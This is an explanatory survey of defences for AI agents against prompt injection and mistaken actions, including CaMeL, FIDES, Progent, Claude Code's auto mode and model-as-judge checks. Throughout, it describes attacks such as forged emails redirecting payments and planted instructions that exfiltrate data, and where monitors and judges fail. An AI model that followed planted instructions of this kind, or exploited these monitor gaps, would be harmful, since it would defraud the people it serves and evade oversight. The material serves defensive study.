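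On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's findings therefore didn't stop anything, and the 1.0% mainly shows that the model, GPT-4o, wrote good policies. When a human reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

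*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that adversarial text in a tool's reply may lead Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The solver answers this objection well if the approver reads each expansion properly. But narrowing a policy can go wrong too. If an attacker could make the Slack lookup return "eve", limiting messages to "eve" would count as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking for approval, because the solver compares permissions and doesn't check where a value came from.

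Zhang, Su and colleagues automate the rules further. In their design, AgentSandbox, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile, and a temporary agent handles each task and is given only the data it needs. A learning process adjusts what the temporary agent may know based on how well earlier tasks went. It stores the resulting policies as prompts, so models apply the policies as well as write them. A fixed firewall then checks everything that goes in or out.

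On AgentDojo, attacks against AgentSandbox succeeded 4.34% of the time on average. The paper's text gives 58.84% for an undefended agent, but the figures in its table average about 44.4%. AgentSandbox completed 82.00% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.81% for the undefended agent. Zhang, Su and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and their main experiment used one model and one type of attack.

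### May a model grant permission?

Conseca and Progent use a model to write the rules and ordinary code to apply them. A model could also judge each call as it arrives. Christodorescu and colleagues warn against depending on this, because attackers can look for the few requests that the model wrongly approves. Nobody can prove that a language model always enforces a rule, as engineers sometimes can for a conventional program.

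Fixed rules, however, cover only the cases people anticipated. A coding agent may need thousands of different commands, many of them safe in one folder and destructive in another. Claude Code used to leave users to decide which commands to allow, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts, many probably without reading them closely. In auto mode, now the default on several plans, a model decides instead. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, told InfoQ (2026) that AI now approves actions as well as taking them.

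In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick filter passes most calls and sends uncertain ones to a slower analysis. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, which describes the research preview, explains that the reviewing model doesn't receive tool results or Claude's own text, so an instruction on a web page can't manipulate it directly. The security company Backslash Security quotes Anthropic's finding that the reviewer missed 17% of the cases in which the agent actually tried to do more than the user intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that some risky actions may get through, for example when the user's intent is unclear.

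An attacker who manipulates the model can do more damage if the model can loosen decisions as well as tighten them. If the checkpoint takes the stricter of two results, one from the fixed rules and one from the model, a manipulated model can at worst approve something the rules already allow or block legitimate work. If the model can overrule a denial, a single successful manipulation can release a $50,000 refund.

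Google's Beyond Zero mostly follows the stricter design, with a fixed floor and a reasoning engine that adds challenges, although Valente and Zalewski hope the engine can eventually waive some challenges. Anthropic's auto mode gives the model more power, because the model's approval replaces a person's for calls that the user's fixed "deny" and "ask" rules don't mention. Auto mode applies those rules before the model reviews anything, so the model can't overturn them.

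The best argument for letting a model loosen the rules is that, if it can only tighten them, the fixed rules must be broad enough for every legitimate task. They may then allow so much that the model is the only real protection. Progent and OBPE partly solve this problem by letting a company set a fixed outer limit and apply a narrower policy inside it. A model can write the narrower policy, as in Progent, and its mistakes can't permit anything the company's limit forbids.

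For the shop, the choice should depend on how much harm a wrong approval could do. A model could reasonably decide whether a customer's photo justifies a $15 damage refund, as long as fixed rules cap the amount and number of these refunds. It shouldn't be able to raise the $100 limit, because a customer could write a message that manipulates it into doing so. Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, has a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Gusto's MCP traffic goes through a proxy that restricts the agents' permissions before auto mode makes any decision.

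## Tracing where the arguments came from

Suppose an employee at the kettle shop tells a payments agent, "Pay Harlow the $2,400 we owe for the March delivery." Harlow is a known supplier. The agent searches the inbox for Harlow's bank details, finds a recent forged email with a new account number, and proposes to pay $2,400 into that account.

The call passes every rule that checks calls one at a time. The agent may make payments, Harlow is on the list of approved suppliers, and the amount matches an open invoice. The shop should also require the account number to match its supplier records, but that rule blocks the payment when Harlow really has changed banks. In that case the employee might phone Harlow and type the new number into her request. The agent would then make a call with the same supplier, the same amount and, again, an unfamiliar account. The checkpoint can tell the legitimate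 call from the fraudulent one only if it has a record of whether the account number came from the employee or from an email.

An attacker can also influence a call without supplying any of its arguments. An email might tell the agent to pay Harlow's April invoice a month early. The supplier, amount and account would all come from the shop's own records, but the decision to pay would come from the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". The checkpoint therefore also needs a record of what the agent had read when it proposed the call.

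The data an agent reads should sometimes influence what it does. For example, an agent asked to summarise a software issue may find that it depends on another issue, and summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues write that this kind of influence differs from prompt injection in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

### Labels on the payment, step by step

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s for following data through a computer system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

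When a tool reads a value, software outside the model attaches a label with two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on who could have written the value. The confidentiality part lists who may read it.

The labels then follow the data through every operation. Anything made from a trusted and an untrusted value is untrusted. Only people who may read every part of a combination may read the whole, so for two values *x* and *y*:

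- integrity(*xy*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted
- readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Before each call, the checkpoint compares the labels with the tool's rule. For the payment tool, the decision to pay and the account number must both be trusted. For the email tool, every recipient must be among the readers of the text. In the Harlow case the labels might look like this:

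| Value | Source | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harlow" and $2,400 | The employee's request | Trusted | Finance team |
| New account number | The email | Untrusted | Finance team and the sender |
| Supplier list | The shop's records | Trusted | Finance team |
| A reply that quotes the email and the list | Both | Untrusted | Finance team |

The checkpoint blocks the forged payment because the account number in the call came from an untrusted source. If the employee had typed the number herself, the call would have gone through. If the email's sender also asks the agent to reply with the shop's supplier list, the checkpoint blocks that call too, because the sender isn't allowed to read the list.

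The confidentiality rule is useful even without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues point out that one tool can bring a secret into the model's context and an ordinary message can then leak it. But a strict rule would also stop the employee from deliberately sending the list to an outside auditor. Costa and colleagues therefore allow a looser version, in which secret data may leave if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, because the user probably meant to send it.

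### When labels spread too far

Nobody can say exactly which words in a model's context influenced its answer, so it is safest to assume they all did. Once the payments agent has read one outside email, everything it proposes is untrusted, including a payment to the account in the shop's own records.

This makes a labelled agent much less useful. Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. The same agent completed 37.5% when the researchers enforced labels, although nobody was attacking it.

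One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text, and it refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, without seeing their contents.

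The pattern protects the plan but not the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. For example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may extract the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read any malicious text. The forged account number would get through the same way.

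### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two models with labels. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the Harlow payment, the program might be:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Harlow")
account = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account number in [email]",
    output_schema=AccountNumber
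)
pay(supplier="Harlow", amount=2400, account=account)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it tags every variable with the sources of its value and the people who may read it. Because the tags show that "account" derives from "email", the interpreter stops at the last line and can refuse the payment or ask the user. The attacker's text can change a variable's value but can't add a line to the program.

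The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an account number is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's own machine, and the company that hosts the privileged model would never receive the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo while giving strong guarantees, a claim Willison quotes with approval. They also wrote that prompt injection isn't fully solved, partly because users have to write and maintain the security policies. Willison says he has trouble with such policies himself, despite having worked in application security for two decades.

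The guarantees make agents slower and less able to complete tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compared their own agent with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30% on the benchmark as a whole and use more tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), tracking data in variables also adds substantial running time, which is a problem for agents that have to respond quickly.

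This loss should shrink somewhat, because CaMeL depends on a model that can write a correct program before it has seen any data, and models have become much better at programming since 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, expects a smaller loss for the same reason. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a different objection, that Python makes it hard to analyse a program's data flows before running it.

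### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. CaMeL fixes the plan at the start, while the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time. FIDES also hides less, replacing a value with a variable only if showing the value would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can therefore still read trusted fields such as the amount of a transaction.

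Suppose a user says, "Check my last three emails, and if one contains a meeting request, put it in my calendar." The planner's next step depends on what the emails contain. In FIDES, the planner sends a quarantined model the question "Is there a request for a meeting?" and restricts the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy can let the planner act on it because a single bit is too small to hold an attacker's instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and guests into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

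An account number isn't a yes-or-no answer, so the Harlow payment would still fail if the policy requires a trusted account.

After the researchers removed misjudged cases, 152 of the benchmark's attacks had succeeded against the ordinary GPT-4o agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open untrusted variables. With the checks on, none succeeded. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the test shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A company has to label its own data correctly without knowing the attacks in advance.

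On average across the four settings, the undefended agent completed about 84% of its tasks, the ordinary agent with checks about 42%, and FIDES with checks about 50%. Travel was an exception. There, the ordinary agent with checks did better (73%) than FIDES (41%), because many travel tools could safely run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES reached 68% on travel and beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points overall. Both models are old now, so FIDES could probably complete more tasks today.

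Many of the remaining failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks them because its labels don't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one.

Kolluri and colleagues think the comparison with undefended agents is unfair. Real agents usually ask a person before they do anything consequential, but the benchmark lets the undefended agent act freely and counts a blocked action as a failure for the defended one. They would instead compare how many approvals each agent needs. Labels reduce that number, because the agent has to ask only about calls whose labels break a rule.

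### Who may lift a label

If Harlow really has changed banks and announced it by email, somebody has to turn the untrusted account number into a trusted one. Researchers call this endorsement. The equivalent step for secrets is declassification, which lets more people read a value.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It takes the labels and rules into account when planning and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the agent reads the list as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten separate actions. If she endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA's completion rate without human help was up to 9% higher than FIDES's, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions.

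The researchers counted those interventions with no attack under way and assumed that the user would approve. In practice, a user who endorses a ten-item list all at once has only one chance to spot a bad item in it. The researchers left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because whether a secret may be released depends so much on the situation that they preferred to ask the user about each call.

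*Agent libOS* (2026) cites older research that sorts declassification rules by what is released, who releases it, where and when. The shop would do well to specify all four in writing. For example, it might let the finance manager release the supplier list, without bank details, to the auditor's address during the annual audit. A general permission to "share supplier data when necessary" would make the labels ineffective.

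Ordinary software can sometimes do the endorsing. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that compares an untrusted value with something the attacker can't influence, such as the user's instruction or a short list of options that the planner wrote in advance. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get their own value accepted. For Harlow, the software would compare the number in the email with the one in the supplier records. If they match, the payment goes ahead without a question; otherwise, the employee has to phone. The method doesn't work for a request such as "follow the instructions on screen", because the user hasn't supplied anything to compare with.

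### Where the tracking has gaps

A label protects a value only as far as the software tracks that value. Information can also leak through the choice of action. If an agent sends a harmless email only when an account balance is above a threshold, anyone who receives the email learns something about the balance, although the message doesn't contain it. Costa and colleagues knowingly don't prevent such leaks in FIDES. Preventing them would more or less mean stopping an agent that had read anything secret from doing anything an outsider might observe.

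Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to track a secret in the parts of a program that don't run and in the ordinary code around the interpreter. So they designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label and lifting a label requires an explicit command that an auditor can find. They proved its main security property in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks turned off.

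Even a correct tracker can be imprecise. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own new tracker, NeuroTaint. FIDES apparently flagged 94 of 140 cases in which untrusted data was present but hadn't affected the action, while NeuroTaint flagged one. FIDES also seems to have missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data had affected which action the agent took, while NeuroTaint missed three. NeuroTaint estimates influence more closely, but an estimate is weaker than the rule in FIDES, which assumes that everything the model has read could have influenced the action.

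CaMeL and FIDES also need tools with meaningful names and arguments, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, and an agent that works by clicking on a screen has none. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that FIDES hid so much that the planner had no information about the screen. The researchers got it to work by giving the planner yes-or-no answers. One such answer is nearly harmless, but 20 can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the researchers also had to limit how many steps the agent could take.

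### Two rules that don't track values

CaMeL needs its own interpreter, and FIDES needs its own planner. A company that has neither can still limit which abilities it gives a single agent.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. He gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code, and publish changes containing that code. He advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. He doesn't trust products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in security.

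The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover the forged Harlow email, which takes money and leaves the data alone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does cover it. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

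The payments agent reads outside email, uses the bank account and moves money, so it has all three properties. Under Meta's rule it may not work unsupervised. The shop could have a person confirm each payment, or let the agent read email only from senders it trusts. The second option would still let in email from a criminal who has taken over Harlow's real mailbox, since that address is trusted.

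In the newsletter issue *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison called the rule the best practical advice available. The same issue reports that researchers who adapted their attacks as they went got through most of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. Willison later updated the issue to object that Meta's diagram had marked untrusted input plus the power to change things as "safe" if the agent has no private data. This pair can still do harm. For instance, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public web page could publish whatever a commenter wanted. Meta says that following the rule isn't enough and doesn't replace least privilege.

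### Permissions that only shrink

Meta allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session, as long as the change is one-way. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Cloudflare made this idea central to its Agent Access Model in August 2026. Anything a run touches can only reduce what it may still do, a mechanism Cloudflare calls the Trust Ratchet.

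In Cloudflare's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance channel. It starts with permission to fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post the summary. The report counts as protected data, so when it arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until the system has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk and every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

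One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the call because this run lost access to the support desk before the agent read the ledger. The summary can't carry the data out either, because it has a fixed format of status and totals, with no free text.

The ratchet is far simpler than CaMeL because it needs no record of where each value came from, but it is also cruder. The shop could decide that an agent can no longer pay unfamiliar accounts once it has read outside email. That would stop the forged payment, but it would also stop the legitimate one, in which the employee typed the account number herself, if the agent had opened an outside email first. Nobody can restore the permission during the run, so she would have to start a new task.

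Cloudflare admits that a broad policy will block harmless work along with attacks, and that the ratchet can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls. Cloudflare describes an architecture but reports no measurements.

Cloudflare also does not claim that anyone can yet build the model for an agent that several people share. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not, and the agent has summarised a discussion that draws on them. If Bob asks about the discussion, a full answer leaks the figures. An agent limited to what both are allowed to see is much less useful to Alice. Cloudflare suggests labelling each item in the agent's context and comparing the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking, which leads back to information-flow control.

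### When a trusted source is wrong

A "trusted" label records who could have written a value, so the value can still be wrong if someone the shop trusts makes a mistake. Harlow's own clerk may read two digits in the wrong order over the phone. Or a colleague may have copied a forged account number into the supplier records last month, in which case every payment since has used a number labeled "trusted".

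An agent can also reason badly from trusted data. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, so the agent could read only trusted fields such as amounts and dates. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening any descriptions. No untrusted value had influenced the decision, so the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

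## Checking whether a permitted action is correct

The agent that changed a user's password because one payment looked large had permission to change it and used only trusted data. To prevent a mistake like that, a company has to check whether the action is based on facts and does what the task requires.

No single check can establish this, so a company needs several. Comparing a number with a limit costs almost nothing and always gives the same answer, while a second language model costs money on every call and can be wrong. It makes sense to run the cheap and certain checks first, because they settle many cases before the expensive ones have to start. Here is that order for the shop's refund agent:

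| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A refund of −$40, or an order number with a missing digit | $40 refunded on someone else's order |
| Lookup in a trusted record | A refund for a kettle that the warehouse never received | A brick returned in the kettle's box |
| Conditions before and after | The same refund sent twice | A breach of a condition that nobody wrote down |
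| Dry run | A script that would change 1,200 prices instead of 12 | A consequence outside the test copy |
| Actual against declared effects | A refund tool that also sends customers' addresses to a stranger | A wrong refund with exactly the declared effects |
| Second model as judge | A damage claim with a photo of a different kettle | A forged photo that convinces both models |

### Format, range and recorded facts

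In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested simple checks for agents that write shell commands. The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 real programs, and four in five were invalid. Two exact checks, one that the shell could parse the command and one that the program existed, caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one.

Another check compared each command's options with the program's help text. With this check, the software caught 95.8% of the invalid commands in a few milliseconds each, but it also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones because it had failed to extract every option from the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option cut these false alarms to 7.0% without missing more errors, but the test contained no errors involving that type of option. Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, so it is still unknown what share of a real model's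 mistakes these checks would catch.

Some mistakes produce no error message. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file and the text has since moved down by one line, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's test, a one-line shift made such edits corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, provided the software refused ambiguous matches. The shop can likewise require the refund call to contain both the order number and the product name. A mistyped digit would then usually lead to an order without a kettle, and the checkpoint would refuse the refund.

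Next, the shop should look up each fact behind the refund in its records. The records may confirm a claim, contradict it or contain nothing about it. The shop should treat missing information differently from a contradiction, because a parcel that arrived this morning may not have been scanned yet, and that refund should wait.

### Conditions, and guards that come with a proof

A precondition has to hold just before an action, and a postcondition just after it. For the kettle, the precondition might be that nobody has refunded the order yet. The postcondition might be that the total refunded on the order has increased by exactly $40 and nothing else in the ledger has changed. Suppose the payment service's reply gets lost and the agent sends the refund again. The arguments are valid and the warehouse still has the kettle, but the precondition fails because the first refund went through.

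Several groups now use language models to turn such conditions into code and formal verification to check that code. Formal verification proves that a program meets a stated condition for every possible input, while ordinary tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

In Google's system, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) describe in *VeriGuard*, a user states a safety rule in plain English. A model writes a Python function, the guard, that allows or denies actions, along with conditions for the guard itself. It also asks the user about anything ambiguous. After ordinary tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove the statement

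{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

which means that if the preconditions hold when the guard *p* starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

For the shop, the postcondition might be that the guard allows a refund only if it is at most what the customer paid minus earlier refunds. If the model omits the earlier refunds from the postcondition, Nagini can still prove that the guard meets this faulty condition, and the guard will permit the second $40 refund. Miculicich and colleagues therefore want the user to check the conditions by hand. A model also extracts the guard's arguments from the agent's text at run time, so even a proven guard can make a wrong decision if the model misreads an amount.

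On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from between 50% and 64% without a defence to zero with four models. Asking a model whether each action complied with the rules also cut the rate to zero, but agents completed fewer tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 40.2% of tasks under that defence and 63.3% under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof, so this benchmark can't measure how much security the proof provides.

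*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses models to turn prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into formally verified rules in Cedar, the language used for the shop's refund rule. Garby and colleagues went further and verified the harness, so their guarantee covers every agent written in their language, even one that generates and runs code.

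*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a solver to block requests that contradict fixed safety axioms, and proves that an agent can then never reach a forbidden state. But the proof assumes that the request describes everything the action will do. That is reasonable for a refund through a well-built payment service, but a shell script can do almost anything, so a request to run one may not describe all its effects.

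### Trying the action on a copy

A dry run carries out the action in isolation and reports what would change. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, does this for shell commands. It runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the real files and holds back any network requests. It then uses the command's calls to the operating system to work out which files the command read, copied or tried to send. If the policy allows these effects, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

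In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and runs exactly the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. The researchers also proved that seven properties of their policy hold for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never goes to an outside server.

In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attack runs whose actions it could model and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Those totals exclude background processes and database operations, which Tether can so far only block outright, and attacks such as a harmful edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change. According to the researchers, 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They refined the policy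 on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so it may raise more false alarms elsewhere.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security teams that first tests its countermeasures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the company's network. The simulation might show that quarantining a suspicious machine would disconnect the only active DNS server, which other computers need to find each other. A twin only predicts effects, so an outdated copy could miss a dependency. Tether avoids this problem for files because it applies the same changes it has just examined.

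### Comparing a tool's effects with its description

A dry run lists effects, but someone still has to decide which of them should happen. One way to decide is to compare them with the tool's own description. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses this comparison to vet tools before an agent may use them.

ToolGuardian starts with a tool's description and adds a record of the tool's system calls. It then runs the tool with typical inputs and simulated outside services, and records what the tool reads, changes and sends. If the source code is available, it also checks the code for behaviour that the run didn't trigger. If a PDF converter contacts an unfamiliar server but its description mentions no network connection, ToolGuardian records a mismatch. Written rules then determine whether to reject the tool, restrict it, attach a warning or admit it.

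Ravindran and Deochake tested 16 tools. Eight were malicious variants of real open-source tools, with the original descriptions left unchanged. The rules rejected these numbers of tools:

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects in the trial run | 6 | 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

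With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, so the descriptions were useless in this test. The trial run helped, but it can't reveal behaviour that starts only under untested conditions. Source code can reveal such behaviour, but it also made legitimate administrative tools look dangerous. ToolGuardian performed best with the trial run and without source code, but it still restricted all eight harmless tools. The test included so few tools that one different decision would change the accuracy by six percentage points.

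ToolGuardian also checks calls while an agent works. In one example, an agent uses two legitimate tools, one to read customer records from a database and another to put them in a GitHub project. Each call is acceptable by itself, but ToolGuardian blocks the combination. It classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, though the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules. They warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a wrong or missing rule can still lead to a wrong decision.

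### Fixing the plan before reading outside data

A checker can sometimes catch a harmful sequence of calls, like the one behind the leak into GitHub, before the first call is made. In a plan-then-execute design, a planner model writes out all the steps before the agent reads any outside data, and an executor then carries them out. CaMeL's short programs are one version of this. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) suggests putting a verifier between the planner and the executor. The verifier can be a person, ordinary software or another model. The paper also gives the executor only the tool for the current step, so an agent adding up costs can't send an email.

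As with CaMeL, a web page can't add a step to the plan but can still influence the data. If the plan is to summarise a report from a website and email the summary to the chief executive, the email may contain an attacker's text.

Checking the plan can catch mistakes that don't appear in any single step. For example, a plan might have the agent close a customer's account before refunding money to it, or replace a faulty kettle without asking for the old one back. A missing step produces no tool call, so a checkpoint that examines only calls can't detect the omission.

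The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that checks robots' plans a few actions at a time for missing prerequisites, wrong positions and redundant actions. In another method, a model criticises a plan and the planner revises it. Across four models, the critic found up to 90% of the faults, up to 100% of its objections were correct, and 96.5% of the plans settled within three rounds.

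Checking the plan can't replace checking each step, because the plan doesn't yet contain the account numbers or amounts that the agent has to look up. A fixed plan also fails when something unexpected happens. If the planner is then allowed to write a new plan, it may already have read outside data, which brings back some of the risk of prompt injection.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the whole task at the end, when the values are known but nothing has left the system. Changes to files go into a temporary copy, while messages and outside requests wait in an outbox. In the paper's example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step is normal for that job, but the message is derived from logs that contain the key.

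In the researchers' test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect. The researchers also built versions of existing defences for comparison, which stopped 14. The test suited Cordon's approach because every workflow used several tools. An outbox is awkward when the agent needs a reply for its next step, such as the confirmation number from a booking.

### Why most alarms can be false

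Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A checker flags 90% of the wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 45 wrong actions, misses 5 and flags 199 correct ones, so only about 18% of the 244 actions it flags are actually wrong.

The general formula uses the share of actions that are wrong (*b*), the share of those that the checker catches (*r*) and the share of correct actions that it flags (*f*):

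share of alarms that are real = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When errors are this rare, catching more of them barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if the checker caught all 50, only about 20% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it would have to flag no more than about 0.45% of the correct actions. At the 7% false alarm rate of Althoubi's improved command check, it would raise about 700 false alarms a day. Sistla and colleagues expect the same problem with Tether, because real attacks are rare and so most of what it blocks will be harmless.

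Suppose the company first uses a fixed rule to check each action against its records. The rule blocks 30 of the 50 wrong actions and no correct ones. The checker then catches 18 of the remaining 20, so 2 get through, but it still raises 199 false alarms.

The rule helps more if it can also clear actions. Suppose 8,000 actions match the records in every detail, and the company lets them skip the checker:

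| | Checker alone | Rule blocks 30 errors first | Rule also clears 8,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong actions missed | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 199 | 199 | 39 |
| Share of the checker's alarms that are real | 18% | 8% | 32% |

The last column assumes that all 8,000 cleared actions are correct. In the shop, the refund for the brick could be among them, and no later check would examine it. The calculation also assumes that the checker still catches 90% of the remaining errors. The checker would probably do worse, because the lookup has already removed the easy ones.

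### A second model as judge

The checker in this example could be a second language model. A model can compare a photo of a cracked kettle with the product listing, which no fixed rule can do well. It can also catch a random slip, such as an agent copying the wrong line from a list, because it probably won't make the same slip.

The benefit is smaller if both models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

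For example, if two judges were each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so the second judge misses roughly three in five of the first one's errors. A majority vote of the three real models was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is

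*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five small open models, each run with two prompts, served as ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models have a correlation of 0.56 and are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

It isn't clear that buying the second model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

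Mixing strong and weak models worked somewhat better. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first dataset, though, GPT, Claude and Grok alone did better than the whole group. All these studies concern judgements of text, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for tool calls.

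Sistla and colleagues tested a model that judges actions by giving it the runs from their Tether test. The model was the classifier in an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, where it replaces approval prompts. The classifier caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it wrongly stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). It missed attacks inside scripts whose behaviour wasn't visible from the command line, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs that Tether can model.

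The same text can also mislead both models. If a customer's email misleads the agent with a false claim that a kettle arrived broken, it may also mislead a judge that reads it. The reviewing models in Claude Code and Chrome avoid this by not reading tool results or web pages. But a judge of damage claims has to read something from the customer, because the shop has no other evidence.

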